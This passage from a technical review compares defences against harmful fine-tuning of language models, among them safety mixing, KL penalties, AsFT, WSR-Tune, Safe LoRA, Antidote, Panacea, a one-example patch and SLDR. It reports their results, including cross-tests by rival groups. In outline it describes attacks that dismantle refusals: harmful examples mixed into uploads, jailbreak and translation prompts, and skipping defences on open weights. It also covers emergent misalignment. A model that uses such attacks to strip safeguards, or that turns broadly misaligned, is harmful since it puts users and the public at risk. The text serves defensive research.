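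| Obedience examples | 79.5 / 44.8 / 8.1 | none |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 / 3.8 / 3.2 | 51.7 / 51.9 / 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 / 3.3 / 3.2 | 99.1 / 99.1 / 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 / 2.9 / 2.0 | 41.7 / 41.6 / 37.4 |

The constraint made a very large difference against the two attacks. On harmless data, however, warm-up alone achieved almost all of the safety gain without reducing task performance. An honest developer might therefore get most of the benefit by starting training more gently, and comparing a defence with an undefended baseline that lacks warm-up will make the defence's contribution look larger than it is.

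The 4.3-point loss on GSM8K did not recur with Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, which scored 63.3% without the defence and 63.6% with it. The constraint had to be concentrated on the opening tokens to preserve both safety and accuracy. Setting $\beta_t = 2$ at every token kept the harmful score after the 100-example attack to 0.5 but reduced GSM8K accuracy to 2.1%. Setting it to 0.1 at every token kept accuracy at 39.4%, but the attack succeeded 86.2% of the time.

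None of these runs mixed harmful examples with a customer's task, so they don't show how much task performance is lost while the defence is resisting an attack. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, which tests such mixtures, selects tokens by identity instead of position. It compares the confidence of an aligned model and its base model on harmful questions, and picks the 50 tokens on which they differ most. This is more flexible than protecting five fixed positions, since a refusal can begin later in an answer.

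### The direction of change in the parameters

A provider can also allow large changes to the parameters but only in certain directions. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between the aligned model and its unaligned base model, $d = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, as its guide. Yang's group moved several models' parameters along this alignment direction and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, and measured how far they could go in each before safety broke down. Llama-2 could move about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one, and Qwen-2 about 44 times as far. The group calls this safe region a narrow safety basin.

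AsFT splits each update $\Delta W$ into a part along the alignment direction and a part at right angles to it, and penalises the second part:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert (I - C)\,\Delta W \rVert_2, \qquad C = d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top.$$

Safe LoRA makes a similar projection after training. AsFT needs no safety examples, but it does need the base model's weights, which the developers of many open models publish. When those weights are unavailable, a variant of AsFT estimates a harmful direction from harmful data instead. This variant protected less well. It reduced the average harmful score on AGNews across five dataset sizes from 14.8 to 9.0, while the main version reduced it to 3.2.

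When a tenth of the data was harmful, AsFT substantially lowered the harmful score on every task and model that Yang and colleagues tried, and accuracy sometimes rose. They found that any $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 worked, so a provider would not need to tune it much.

The loss in task performance may not always be so small. In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly any update, including one that teaches mathematics, is almost at right angles to a given direction. Penalising movement outside the alignment direction may therefore come close to penalising all movement.

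Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found evidence of this when they tested AsFT as a rival to their own method. When they fine-tuned all parameters of Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, accuracy was 41.2% without a defence and 19.7% with AsFT. Yang's group had reported that AsFT raised accuracy on the same model and task from 23.8% to 26.0%. But Qi and colleagues measured the model's accuracy at 25.5% before any fine-tuning. Prompts and scoring may differ between the studies, but it appears that the undefended training in Yang's experiment did almost nothing to improve the model's mathematics. When training would not improve a model anyway, a defence that keeps it near its starting point has no improvement to prevent.

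Kim's group argue that the ordinary coordinates of the parameters are part of the problem. Safety-relevant information is spread over many individual weights, so a defender who freezes some of them leaves others exposed. Their method, WSR-Tune, changes coordinates before freezing anything. For each chosen layer, it collects the inputs $H$ that the layer receives while the model processes harmful prompts with refusals. The main directions of variation in these inputs are the columns of $U$ in

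$$H H^\top = U \Sigma U^\top,$$

and the layer's weights in the new coordinates are $\widetilde{W} = WU$. This rotation leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. WSR-Tune then scores each new weight by how strongly the loss on the safety data responds to it,

$$G = \sum_{x \in D_{\text{safe}}} \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \widetilde{W}} \right|,$$

freezes the top 10% in each layer, and trains the rest as usual.

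The table compares both methods with undefended training. Yang's group used data that was 10% harmful. Kim's group fine-tuned on harmless data only and then attacked the models with jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusals, so the two groups' harmful scores are not comparable.

| Defence and tester | Model and task | Harmful score: without / with | Accuracy: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
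| AsFT, Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, AGNews | 17.6 / 4.0 | 84.3 / 84.3 |
| AsFT, Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 56.0 / 14.4 | 23.8 / 26.0 |
| AsFT, Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, AGNews | 73.6 / 15.2 | 90.3 / 92.3 |
| AsFT, Yang and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B, AGNews | 49.2 / 5.2 | 90.3 / 87.9 |
| AsFT, Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 20.8 / 5.3 | 41.2 / 19.7 |
| AsFT, Kim and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 5.4 / 4.8 | 69.8 / 36.6 |
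| AsFT, Kim and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 3.6 / 3.7 | 67.3 / 71.6 |
| WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 20.8 / 6.9 | 41.2 / 39.0 |
| WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 5.4 / 5.0 | 69.8 / 70.8 |
| WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 3.6 / 2.7 | 67.3 / 70.8 |

WSR-Tune kept accuracy much closer to the undefended level than AsFT did on Llama-2 and Gemma-2, for similar safety. It is less clear how much rotating the coordinates contributes. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the most safety-relevant weights in the ordinary coordinates gave a harmful score of 9.2 with 40.4% accuracy, and the rotation lowered the harmful score by another 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. The rotation mattered more for a Llama-2-7B model that Kim's group had safety-tuned. Freezing 10% of that model's parameters lowered the harmful score from 53.8 to 34.0 in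 the ordinary coordinates and to 14.7 in the rotated ones.

Their main tests count an answer as harmful if it does not begin with a standard refusal phrase, though they say the advantage persisted when a language model judged the answers. Because the fine-tuning data was harmless, the results mostly apply to honest developers, and it is not yet known whether the frozen weights would protect against an upload full of harmful examples.

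*Safety Anchor* (2026) argues that defences that constrain parameters may fail because parameter space is redundant, and training that cannot reach harmful behaviour by one route may find another. In its experiments, these defences weakened markedly as the share of harmful data rose from 5% to 30%. Its own method, which acts on what it calls a geometric bottleneck in the model, kept the average harmful score below 10 at 30% harmful data, with accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues, however, say that AsFT stayed safe and effective with up to 60% harmful data.

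### Preventing narrow training from causing broad misbehaviour

Kaczér and colleagues make the widest comparison of penalties with other defences applied during training, but they study a different failure, emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training data to unrelated questions, as in the earlier example of insecure code. They test safety with ordinary open-ended questions and do not measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, so a defence that does well on their test could still fail against the attacks discussed above.

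They used four datasets of 6,000 examples each. One contains code with hidden security flaws, and the other three contain subtly harmful answers to innocent legal, medical and security questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples from each dataset, then asked it 24 general questions and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scores below 50 for coherence.

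A good defence had to meet four criteria: no broad misalignment, normal learning of benign tasks, normal learning of the narrow behaviour in the data, and coherent answers. The third criterion applies even to behaviour no provider wants, such as giving bad medical advice, because customers can have legitimate reasons to train unusual behaviour. It also helps show whether a defence stops misbehaviour from spreading or simply stops the model from learning.

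Besides the KL penalty and LDIFS, they tested three other interventions. Preventive steering pushes the model towards bad behaviour during training so that its parameters don't have to move there. The provider first collects the model's answers under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt, and subtracts the average activations at layer $l$ to get a vector $e^l$. During training it adds this vector to the model's activations,

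$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + \alpha\, e^l,$$

and it removes the addition once training ends. Since the added vector already supplies the bad trait, the training examples put less pressure on the parameters to produce it.

Inoculation prompting does the same with a system prompt. During training the prompt is "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and the provider removes it afterwards. The remaining intervention, interleaving, mixes general examples into the data, much like the safety mixing in the previous section. The added examples are answers to harmless requests and make up an extra 5% of the data.

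For the benign tasks, the researchers built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. At the first altered level, "+" means multiply and "×" means add. They also used FoQA, a set of reading questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers, and trained a smaller model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. All figures in the table are percentages, and those for broad misalignment, incoherence and narrow behaviour are averages over the four misalignment datasets. Interleaving++ is the researchers' improved version of interleaving.

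| Defence | Broadly misaligned | Incoherent | Narrow behaviour learned | OpSwap | FoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 39.5 | not tested |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
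| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 40.3 | not tested |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the broad misalignment and gave the most coherent answers, but the model learned nothing from the altered arithmetic. It scored exactly the same as the untrained model at all three altered levels, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38%. The original model gives the usual answer to a sum a high probability, so every step towards the new answer increases the divergence from it, and the penalty penalises an unusual but harmless change as it would a harmful one.

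Faroese was also new to the model, which scored zero before training, yet the KL penalty slightly improved the result. FoQA likely differs from OpSwap because its answers come from a supplied passage, so the model had to learn an unfamiliar language but didn't have to reverse confident predictions. Most customers' tasks are probably more like FoQA, though tasks that use a company's own codes or conventions might have the same problem as OpSwap.

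Weakening the penalty preserves more of the narrow behaviour but also allows more broad misalignment. On the medical data, a weight of 0.03 left the narrow behaviour intact at 52.5%, with 10.3% broad misalignment. At 0.1 the two figures were 35.8% and 1.6%, and at 0.3 they were 6.6% and zero. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) explores a KL penalty that fades during training, to stop models from picking up unwanted traits from seemingly unrelated data. Applying the penalty mainly early in training fits Qi's finding that much of the damage happens in the first few updates. But it may not be enough, because Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that misalignment returns after very little training without the penalty.

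LDIFS neither helped nor hurt much. Raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 made no clear difference, so the penalty was probably too weak to constrain the model at any setting tested. If so, the experiment doesn't show whether penalising feature distance could protect a language model.

Preventive steering reduced broad misalignment the most, and on FoQA it beat ordinary training by seven points. This advantage also appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment five times. But preventive steering failed in reinforcement learning, where accuracy on GSM8K fell from 66.3% before training to 38.3%. A model improves in reinforcement learning by being rewarded for good answers, and under strong steering it may produce too few of them. Inoculation prompting avoided this failure but left more than half of the broad misalignment in place.

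Random interleaving prevented most of the misalignment and let the model learn everything else, but the model's answers became less coherent as more data was added. The share of its general answers that were incoherent rose from 12.1% with 1% extra data to 29.6% with 20%. This is probably because other models wrote most of the added answers, so training on them pulls the model away from its own way of writing. When the researchers had the original model write new answers to the same prompts, incoherence with 20% extra data was only 14.5%.

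Interleaving++ instead chooses examples that a misaligned model predicts much worse than the aligned one. The researchers trained several misaligned models on datasets other than the one under test. With $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ for the average loss per token of these models on a candidate answer, and $L_0$ for the aligned model's loss, the score is

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_0}{L_0 + \varepsilon},$$

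where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very easy examples from dominating. This is a relative gap in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A high score marks an answer that a drift towards misalignment would make less likely, so training on it pushes back where it matters. The score also favours answers with a low $L_0$, which already resemble the aligned model's own writing, and this probably helps coherence.

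Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, which made answers to general questions less coherent. Interleaving++ adds a keyword filter to plain selection to remove them, and this reduced incoherence at the 5% dose from 17.0% to 13.4%. At a 20% dose, incoherence was 12.8%, less than half the figure for random examples. Scoring 10,000 candidates adds about 0.7 GPU-hours to the 80 needed for 100 fine-tuning runs.

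The advantage shrank with a larger model. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, broad misalignment averaged 30.3% without a defence, 5.2% with random interleaving and 4.5% with Interleaving++. Selection without the refusal filter did worse than random choice, at 11.3%. Random examples no longer harmed coherence at any dose. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences are unreliable. At the 5% dose, steering and the KL penalty still prevented more misalignment than either form of interleaving, with averages of 0.6% and 2.8%, but they again interfered with learning the narrow behaviour. With 50% extra data, Interleaving++ reduced broad misalignment to 0.3% and the model still learned the narrow behaviour. A provider with a larger model may therefore have to pay for more training instead of giving up task performance.

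## The case for repairing the model after fine-tuning

Mixing in safety data and penalising movement both change how the provider trains on the customer's data. A provider can instead run that training as usual, then restore the model's refusals in one step. The repair starts from whatever model the training produced, so in principle it doesn't matter how much harmful data the customer uploaded or how aggressively the provider trained on it.

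Repairing the model after fine-tuning has an advantage because defences applied during training can depend heavily on the training settings. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on GSM8K at several learning rates, with 20% harmful data. At a low rate, Lisa, a defence applied during training, reduced the harmful score from 70.3 to 55.0, but accuracy fell from 14.0% to 5.7%. At the highest rate, the model learned the task, but its harmful score was almost as high with Lisa (77.3) as with no defence (79.8). The paper's own repair method, also called Antidote, lowered the score to 68.8 at that rate, with accuracy of 20.4% instead of 23.3%.

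A repair has to undo the harmful changes from fine-tuning and keep the useful ones. Both are mixed in the same parameters, so the case for repair depends on whether a provider can tell them apart.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a repair that needs no data and no further training, only the weights of the aligned model and of its unaligned base. It uses the same alignment direction and projection that AsFT later built into its training penalty, and works on each layer separately:

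1. Compute the layer's alignment matrix, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$, and the projection onto it, $\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$.
2. Fine-tune with LoRA as usual to get an update $\Delta W$, and measure how similar the update is to its own projection:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W, \hat{C}\Delta W\rangle}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert\,\lVert \hat{C}\Delta W\rVert}.$$

3. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $\hat{C}\Delta W$. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

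Computing $\hat{C}$ takes about two seconds per layer. Hsu and colleagues normally use $C = VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$ instead, which is some 250 times faster and did slightly better in their tests. $C$ multiplies each direction by a factor that grows with the square of how far alignment moved the layer in that direction, so it is not strictly a projection. It mostly keeps the directions that alignment changed most, and it can also shrink the whole update. If $V$ is square and has full rank, the exact projection $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix and removes nothing, so it works only when $V$ is rank-deficient, at least numerically.

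A layer with just two parameters shows what projection can cost. Suppose alignment moved them by $v = (2, 0)$. Projecting onto this direction keeps the first coordinate of an update and sets the second to zero. Suppose also that the customer's task requires the change $(1, 2)$ and the harmful examples in the upload add $(0, 1)$. Fine-tuning then produces $(1, 3)$, the projection is $(1, 0)$, and their similarity is

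$$s = \frac{1\cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0}{\sqrt{10}\cdot 1} \approx 0.32.$$

With $\tau = 0.35$, Safe LoRA replaces $(1, 3)$ with $(1, 0)$, which removes the harmful change but also most of what the model learned about the task. With $\tau = 0.3$, it keeps the whole update, including the harmful part.

An honest customer with the same task would have produced $(1, 2)$, which has a similarity of 0.45, so at $\tau = 0.35$ this customer loses nothing. This is partly luck, because a harmless task that needed $(1, 3)$ would lose as much as the attack did. The projection also leaves a harmful change of $(-1, 0)$ untouched, because the change lies on the alignment line even though it directly reverses part of the alignment.

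The threshold determines how many layers Safe LoRA changes. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. A threshold of 0.35 changed seven layers, about 11% of those with a LoRA update. Harmfulness, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 5, fell from 2.63 to 1.30, and word overlap with the reference summaries fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. Changing more layers tended to reduce task performance more. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed changes to about 35% of its layers, which lowered harmfulness from 1.65 to 1.27 and word overlap from 49.4% to 49.0%. Applying the same repair to a Llama-3 model fine-tuned on clean summaries lowered word overlap by 1.4 points and hardly changed harmfulness.

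After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on harmful examples alone, projecting every layer reduced its harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.06. The repaired model scored 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability, compared with 6.31 for the original model. But discarding the fine-tuning update would have worked just as well, because the uploaded data contained no task to preserve.

### Antidote and Panacea

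Antidote removes parameters instead of directions. The provider runs 2,000 harmful questions and answers through the fine-tuned model and gives each parameter $w_j$ a score borrowed from research on model compression,

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $D$ is the harmful dataset and $X_j$ is the input that $w_j$ multiplies. A parameter scores highly if it is large and receives strong inputs while the model processes harmful text. Antidote sets the highest-scoring parameters to zero, which takes two or three minutes.

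When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Antidote lowered Llama2-7B's average harmful score over four tasks from 77.7 to 65.0, but it also lowered average task performance from 63.3% to 59.8%. On SST2, pruning 1% of the parameters gave a harmful score of 73.6 and 95.0% accuracy, pruning 10% gave 64.6 and 93.4%, and pruning 25% gave 57.0 and 80.1%. A provider can choose how much to prune, but pruning more to reduce the harmful score also reduces accuracy.

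The parameters that Antidote prunes seem mostly to be ones that matter for any kind of text, though Huang and colleagues call them harmful. One of their own tests suggests this, because the average harmful score after pruning was 68.5 when they scored the parameters on harmless task data, compared with 67.4 when they used harmful data.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, began with an even cruder repair. They added random noise to a fine-tuned model's parameters and found that the harmful score fell, but enough noise to make a large difference also ruined accuracy. So they looked for a more selective perturbation $\varepsilon$. Let $g$ be the loss on the customer's data and $h$ the loss on a set of harmful answers. Panacea solves

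$$\max_w \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \le \rho}\; \lambda\,\big[h(w+\varepsilon) - h(w)\big] - g(w).$$

The perturbation should make harmful answers as improbable as possible, within a size limit $\rho$. To a first approximation, the best choice is a step of length $\rho$ along the gradient of the harmful loss,

$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}.$$

Panacea recomputes $\varepsilon$ throughout training, steers the parameters towards values where adding $\varepsilon$ most disrupts harmful answers, and adds the last $\varepsilon$ at the end. It changes the customer's training, since it needs 1,000 harmful examples and three gradients per update instead of one. But almost all of the benefit comes from the final step. The harmful score on GSM8K was 20.1 with that step and 44.3 without it, compared with 45.8 for the undefended model.

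What that step costs depends on the angle $\varphi$ between the gradients of the harmful loss and of the loss on the customer's harmless examples, $g_{\text{task}}$. For a small step,

$$g_{\text{task}}(w+\varepsilon) - g_{\text{task}}(w) \approx \rho\,\lVert\nabla g_{\text{task}}(w)\rVert\cos\varphi.$$

If the gradients for harmful answers and correct task answers are at right angles, a small step that makes harmful answers less likely barely affects task performance. If the gradients point the same way, that step also makes correct task answers less likely.

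At the default settings, repair had little effect on measured accuracy. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly, from 16.2% to 16.7% for Llama2-7B and from 50.3% to 52.1% for Gemma2-9B. Gemma2-9B's harmful score fell from 37.8 to 10.7. On SST2, Llama2-7B's harmful score fell from 55.5 to 32.2, and its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.8%. A tenfold larger $\lambda$ reduced the harmful score on GSM8K to 5.3, but it also reduced accuracy to 8.7%.

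### A single safety example

Zhang and colleagues, whose tests of BackdoorAlign and Lisa were described earlier, propose a much smaller repair in *Safety at One Shot*. They train the fine-tuned model for ten passes on one harmful question paired with a refusal.

They choose the example from 256 candidates. Let $\theta_0$ be the original aligned model, $\theta^*$ the fine-tuned model, and $\theta_i$ the fine-tuned model after patching with candidate $i$. The search minimises

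$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_{\theta_i}) + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{task}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta^*} \,\|\, p_{\theta_i}).$$

The patched model should answer harmful prompts as the original model would and task prompts as the fine-tuned model would. The search picked a general question about getting past security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. Refusals about a single type of harm often worked less well. After an attack with 100 harmful examples, a general refusal lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score from 95.2 to zero, while one about malware lowered it only to 16.4.

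The patch has the best reported results of any repair that changes the model for every request. When the upload combined GSM8K with 100 harmful examples, the patch lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful score from 93.6 to zero and left accuracy at 84.7%. For Mistral-7B, the harmful score fell from 97.0 to 17.3, below the original model's 23.6, and accuracy fell from 51.2% to 51.1%. The patch takes a minute or two to compute. It also worked on GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on database queries, lowering the harmful score from 12.4 to zero and the task score from 100.0 to 99.8, although OpenAI's interface required ten examples. Adding more safety examples improved safety little and noticeably reduced task performance.

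If an attack mainly changes how answers begin, as Qi and colleagues found, a few updates on a single example of a refusal could plausibly undo it.

### Repairing two layers and routing requests

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, apply the repair only to requests that look harmful. To decide where to put it, they take the aligned model and strengthen or weaken one layer at a time, multiplying its weights by $1+\alpha$ or $1-\alpha$. Each time they count refusals on a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. If $c_l^+$ and $c_l^-$ are the counts after strengthening and weakening layer $l$, the layer's score is

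$$\kappa_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\, 0.2\}} \frac{c_l^+(\alpha) - c_l^-(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

A positive score means strengthening the layer produces more refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the highest and lowest scores are in adjacent layers, +200 for layer 13 and −185 for layer 12. After the customer's fine-tuning, SLDR trains a small LoRA adapter on only those two layers, using 100 harmful questions with safe answers.

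A router compares each request's internal representation with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. If it is closer on average to the harmful ones, the model answers with the adapter switched on. Otherwise, the customer gets an answer from the unmodified fine-tuned model.

When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, SLDR lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful score on AGNews from 14.3 to 0.1 and left accuracy at 83.0%. For Mistral-7B on SST2, the harmful score fell from 49.4 to 0.1 and accuracy from 95.2% to 95.1%. Even when 90% of the data was harmful, SLDR lowered Llama's harmful score on SST2 from 35.7 to 0.2, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

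The router preserves accuracy. In a test with 1,500 training examples, leaving the adapter on for every request reduced accuracy on AGNews from 84.3% to 72.7%. The choice of layers seems less important. On Mistral-7B, placing the adapter on other layers gave a harmful score of 0.2 instead of 0.1, with nearly the same accuracy. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-7B (0.9 versus 0.2).

SLDR was much less effective against jailbreak prompts. When attackers translated harmful requests into Zulu, the harmful score fell only from 66.8 to 61.5. The method also works only if the provider runs the model, since anyone who has the weights can leave the adapter off.

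### Tests by rival groups

The groups that proposed these repairs also tested each other's methods. In the table, *Panacea* and *SLDR* used fine-tuning data that was 10% harmful, while *Safety at One Shot* used harmless data. The three papers used different judges. The task score is accuracy, except for database queries, where it is word overlap with a reference answer.

| Repair | Tested in | Model and task | Harmful score: without / with | Task score: without / with |
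|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | *Panacea* | Llama2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 47.2 / 46.8 | 20.0 / 20.5 |
| Safe LoRA | *Panacea* | Gemma2-9B-It, GSM8K | 54.4 / 56.8 | 77.0 / 76.3 |
| Antidote | *Panacea* | Gemma2-9B-It, GSM8K | 54.4 / 31.0 | 77.0 / 76.9 |
| Antidote | *Safety at One Shot* | Llama-2-7B-Chat, database queries | 15.4 / 10.8 | 99.4 / 92.5 |
| Antidote | *SLDR* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AGNews | 14.3 / 1.3 | 83.0 / 71.5 |
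| Panacea | *SLDR* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AGNews | 14.3 / 4.7 | 83.0 / 78.7 |
| Panacea | *SLDR* | Mistral-7B, SST2 | 49.4 / 37.9 | 95.2 / 92.9 |
| One example | *SLDR* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AGNews | 14.3 / 4.1 | 83.0 / 76.0 |
| One example | *SLDR* | Mistral-7B, SST2 | 49.4 / 15.1 | 95.2 / 92.8 |

Safe LoRA barely changed either score, which suggests that the projection altered too little of the model. Hsu and colleagues found that different models need different numbers of projected layers, so a threshold carried over from another model could easily leave too few layers projected.

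The single-example patch held up worst in independent testing. It lowered accuracy on AGNews by seven points, whereas its inventors had found almost no loss on any task. On three other sets of harmful prompts, it made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less safe than no defence. One of these was HEx-PHI, where the harmful score rose from 11.0 to 15.5 in the *SLDR* test, although the patch's inventors had measured a score of zero for the same model. The fine-tuning data, training settings and judge all differed, and the testers were again proposing a rival defence. Still, a repair meant to work whatever the training did shouldn't be so sensitive to these differences.

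### Whether harmful and useful changes are separable

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind Safe LoRA. They fine-tuned aligned models separately on mathematics and on harmful answers, then projected each update onto the main directions of the alignment matrix. The projection kept about the same share of both updates, whereas it should have kept different shares if those directions were specific to safety. Compared with random directions, the alignment directions preserved more of the mathematical ability and more of the harmful behaviour.

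For Llama-2-7B, keeping the top half of the directions preserved about 60% of the gain in mathematics and 52% of the increase in harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on the model. They also found that the harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the reverse of alignment, even though reversing alignment also makes a model harmful.

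They then trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data, which is closer to a real attack, and concluded that safety and usefulness fall together at similar rates. Some of their results were slightly more encouraging, such as a Llama-2-7B run in which a partial update kept 70% of the gain in mathematics but only 48% of the added harmfulness. But random directions did equally well, so the alignment matrix contributed nothing. General capability and over-refusal stayed steady in the two models they checked, so neither explains the result.

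One objection is that researchers can already control refusal by adding or removing a single direction in a model's activations. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this but reply that it shows only local control, in one model at particular layers, whereas Safe LoRA needs a set of directions that is specific to safety and stays the same through fine-tuning. Safe LoRA also selects which layers to project, but when Ponkshe and colleagues projected individual layers of a small Qwen model, none separated safety from learning. Their experiments cover only linear subspaces and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

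In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues found that 20 directions in each weight matrix carried 86% to 95% of the strength of the gradient from a single refusal. Different refusals produced similar gradients, roughly opposite to the harmful ones, and a correction limited to 20 directions restored safety. This explains how one safety example can replace many, but it doesn't show that the directions affect only safety. A task could depend on the same directions, and task performance fell when the researchers added more safety examples, which suggests some overlap.

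The evidence for separability is much stronger for requests than for parameter changes. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using an aligned model's activations. They applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, all trained on harmless data. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The fine-tuned models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests but refused harmful ones less often.

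Two other studies seem to disagree with Cao's result. *Q-realign* (2026) reports that fine-tuning markedly reduces the separation between harmful and harmless activations. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in largely the same subspaces. Their finding is compatible with Cao's, because two groups of activations can vary along the same main directions and still differ consistently along one minor direction, which is enough for a linear probe to separate them.

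The disagreement with *Q-realign* may come from its use of harmful training data or from where in the prompt each group measured. Chat models process a few formatting tokens between the request and the answer. At the last of these tokens, Cao's probe kept a median of 38% of its original separation in the models whose refusals had weakened, and with its original threshold it missed 39% of harmful requests. At the end of the request, it missed at most 3%. A router like SLDR's should therefore be more reliable if it measures at the end of the request, before the formatting tokens, at least after benign fine-tuning.

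## The case for hardening the model before anyone fine-tunes it

Mixing in safety examples, limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model and repairing the finished model all depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the training or hosts the result. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip these steps, so the model's only protection is whatever the developer built into the weights before release.

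Hardening changes the weights so that later harmful training fails or takes too long to be worthwhile. A developer who publishes weights can't reserve the hardened version for attackers, so any loss of performance affects every user even if no attack happens. That includes people who never fine-tune the model and developers who fine-tune it on harmless data. A provider that uses a router such as SLDR's can instead leave ordinary requests to the unmodified model.

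*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for a successful defence. Harmful training should need as many steps as possible to push the model past a chosen level of harmfulness (resistance), and this should hold for harmful examples the defender never saw (generalisation). The hardened model should do ordinary tasks about as well as the original (stability) and learn new harmless tasks about as well and as fast (trainability). General capability measures stability and fine-tuning accuracy measures trainability, and a defence can do very well on one while failing completely on the other.

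### Staying safe under small changes

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sorted fifteen hardening methods into four loss templates. All four build on a standard alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}} = L_s + L_c$, where $L_s$ rewards refusing harmful prompts and $L_c$ rewards good answers to ordinary ones. An attacker tries to lower $L_h$, the loss on harmful answers.

One template trains the model to stay aligned under the worst disturbance $\delta$ from a limited set $\Delta$:

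$$L(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta).$$

Vaccine, an early example, disturbs the model's internal activations during alignment. Harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations for the alignment data, so a model that still refuses after such a shift should be harder to corrupt. The only data Vaccine needs is harmful questions with safe answers. VAA disturbs the weights instead, and puts more emphasis on the group of alignment examples that the model currently handles worse. LoX involves no training. It finds the main directions in which alignment moved the weights, and moves the weights further in those directions. AsFT and Safe LoRA also use the alignment direction, but to restrict later changes.

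This template protects the model only against changes about as large as those in $\Delta$. A larger $\Delta$ would protect against stronger attacks, but the model would also have to work well under larger changes, which would leave it less freedom to fit ordinary tasks.

### Removing harmful information

Another template tries to remove what an attacker would build on:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta).$$

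The minus sign makes training raise the loss on harmful answers, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the activations that harmful text produces. In Representation Noising, or RepNoise, the penalty is the distance between those activations $Z$ and random noise,

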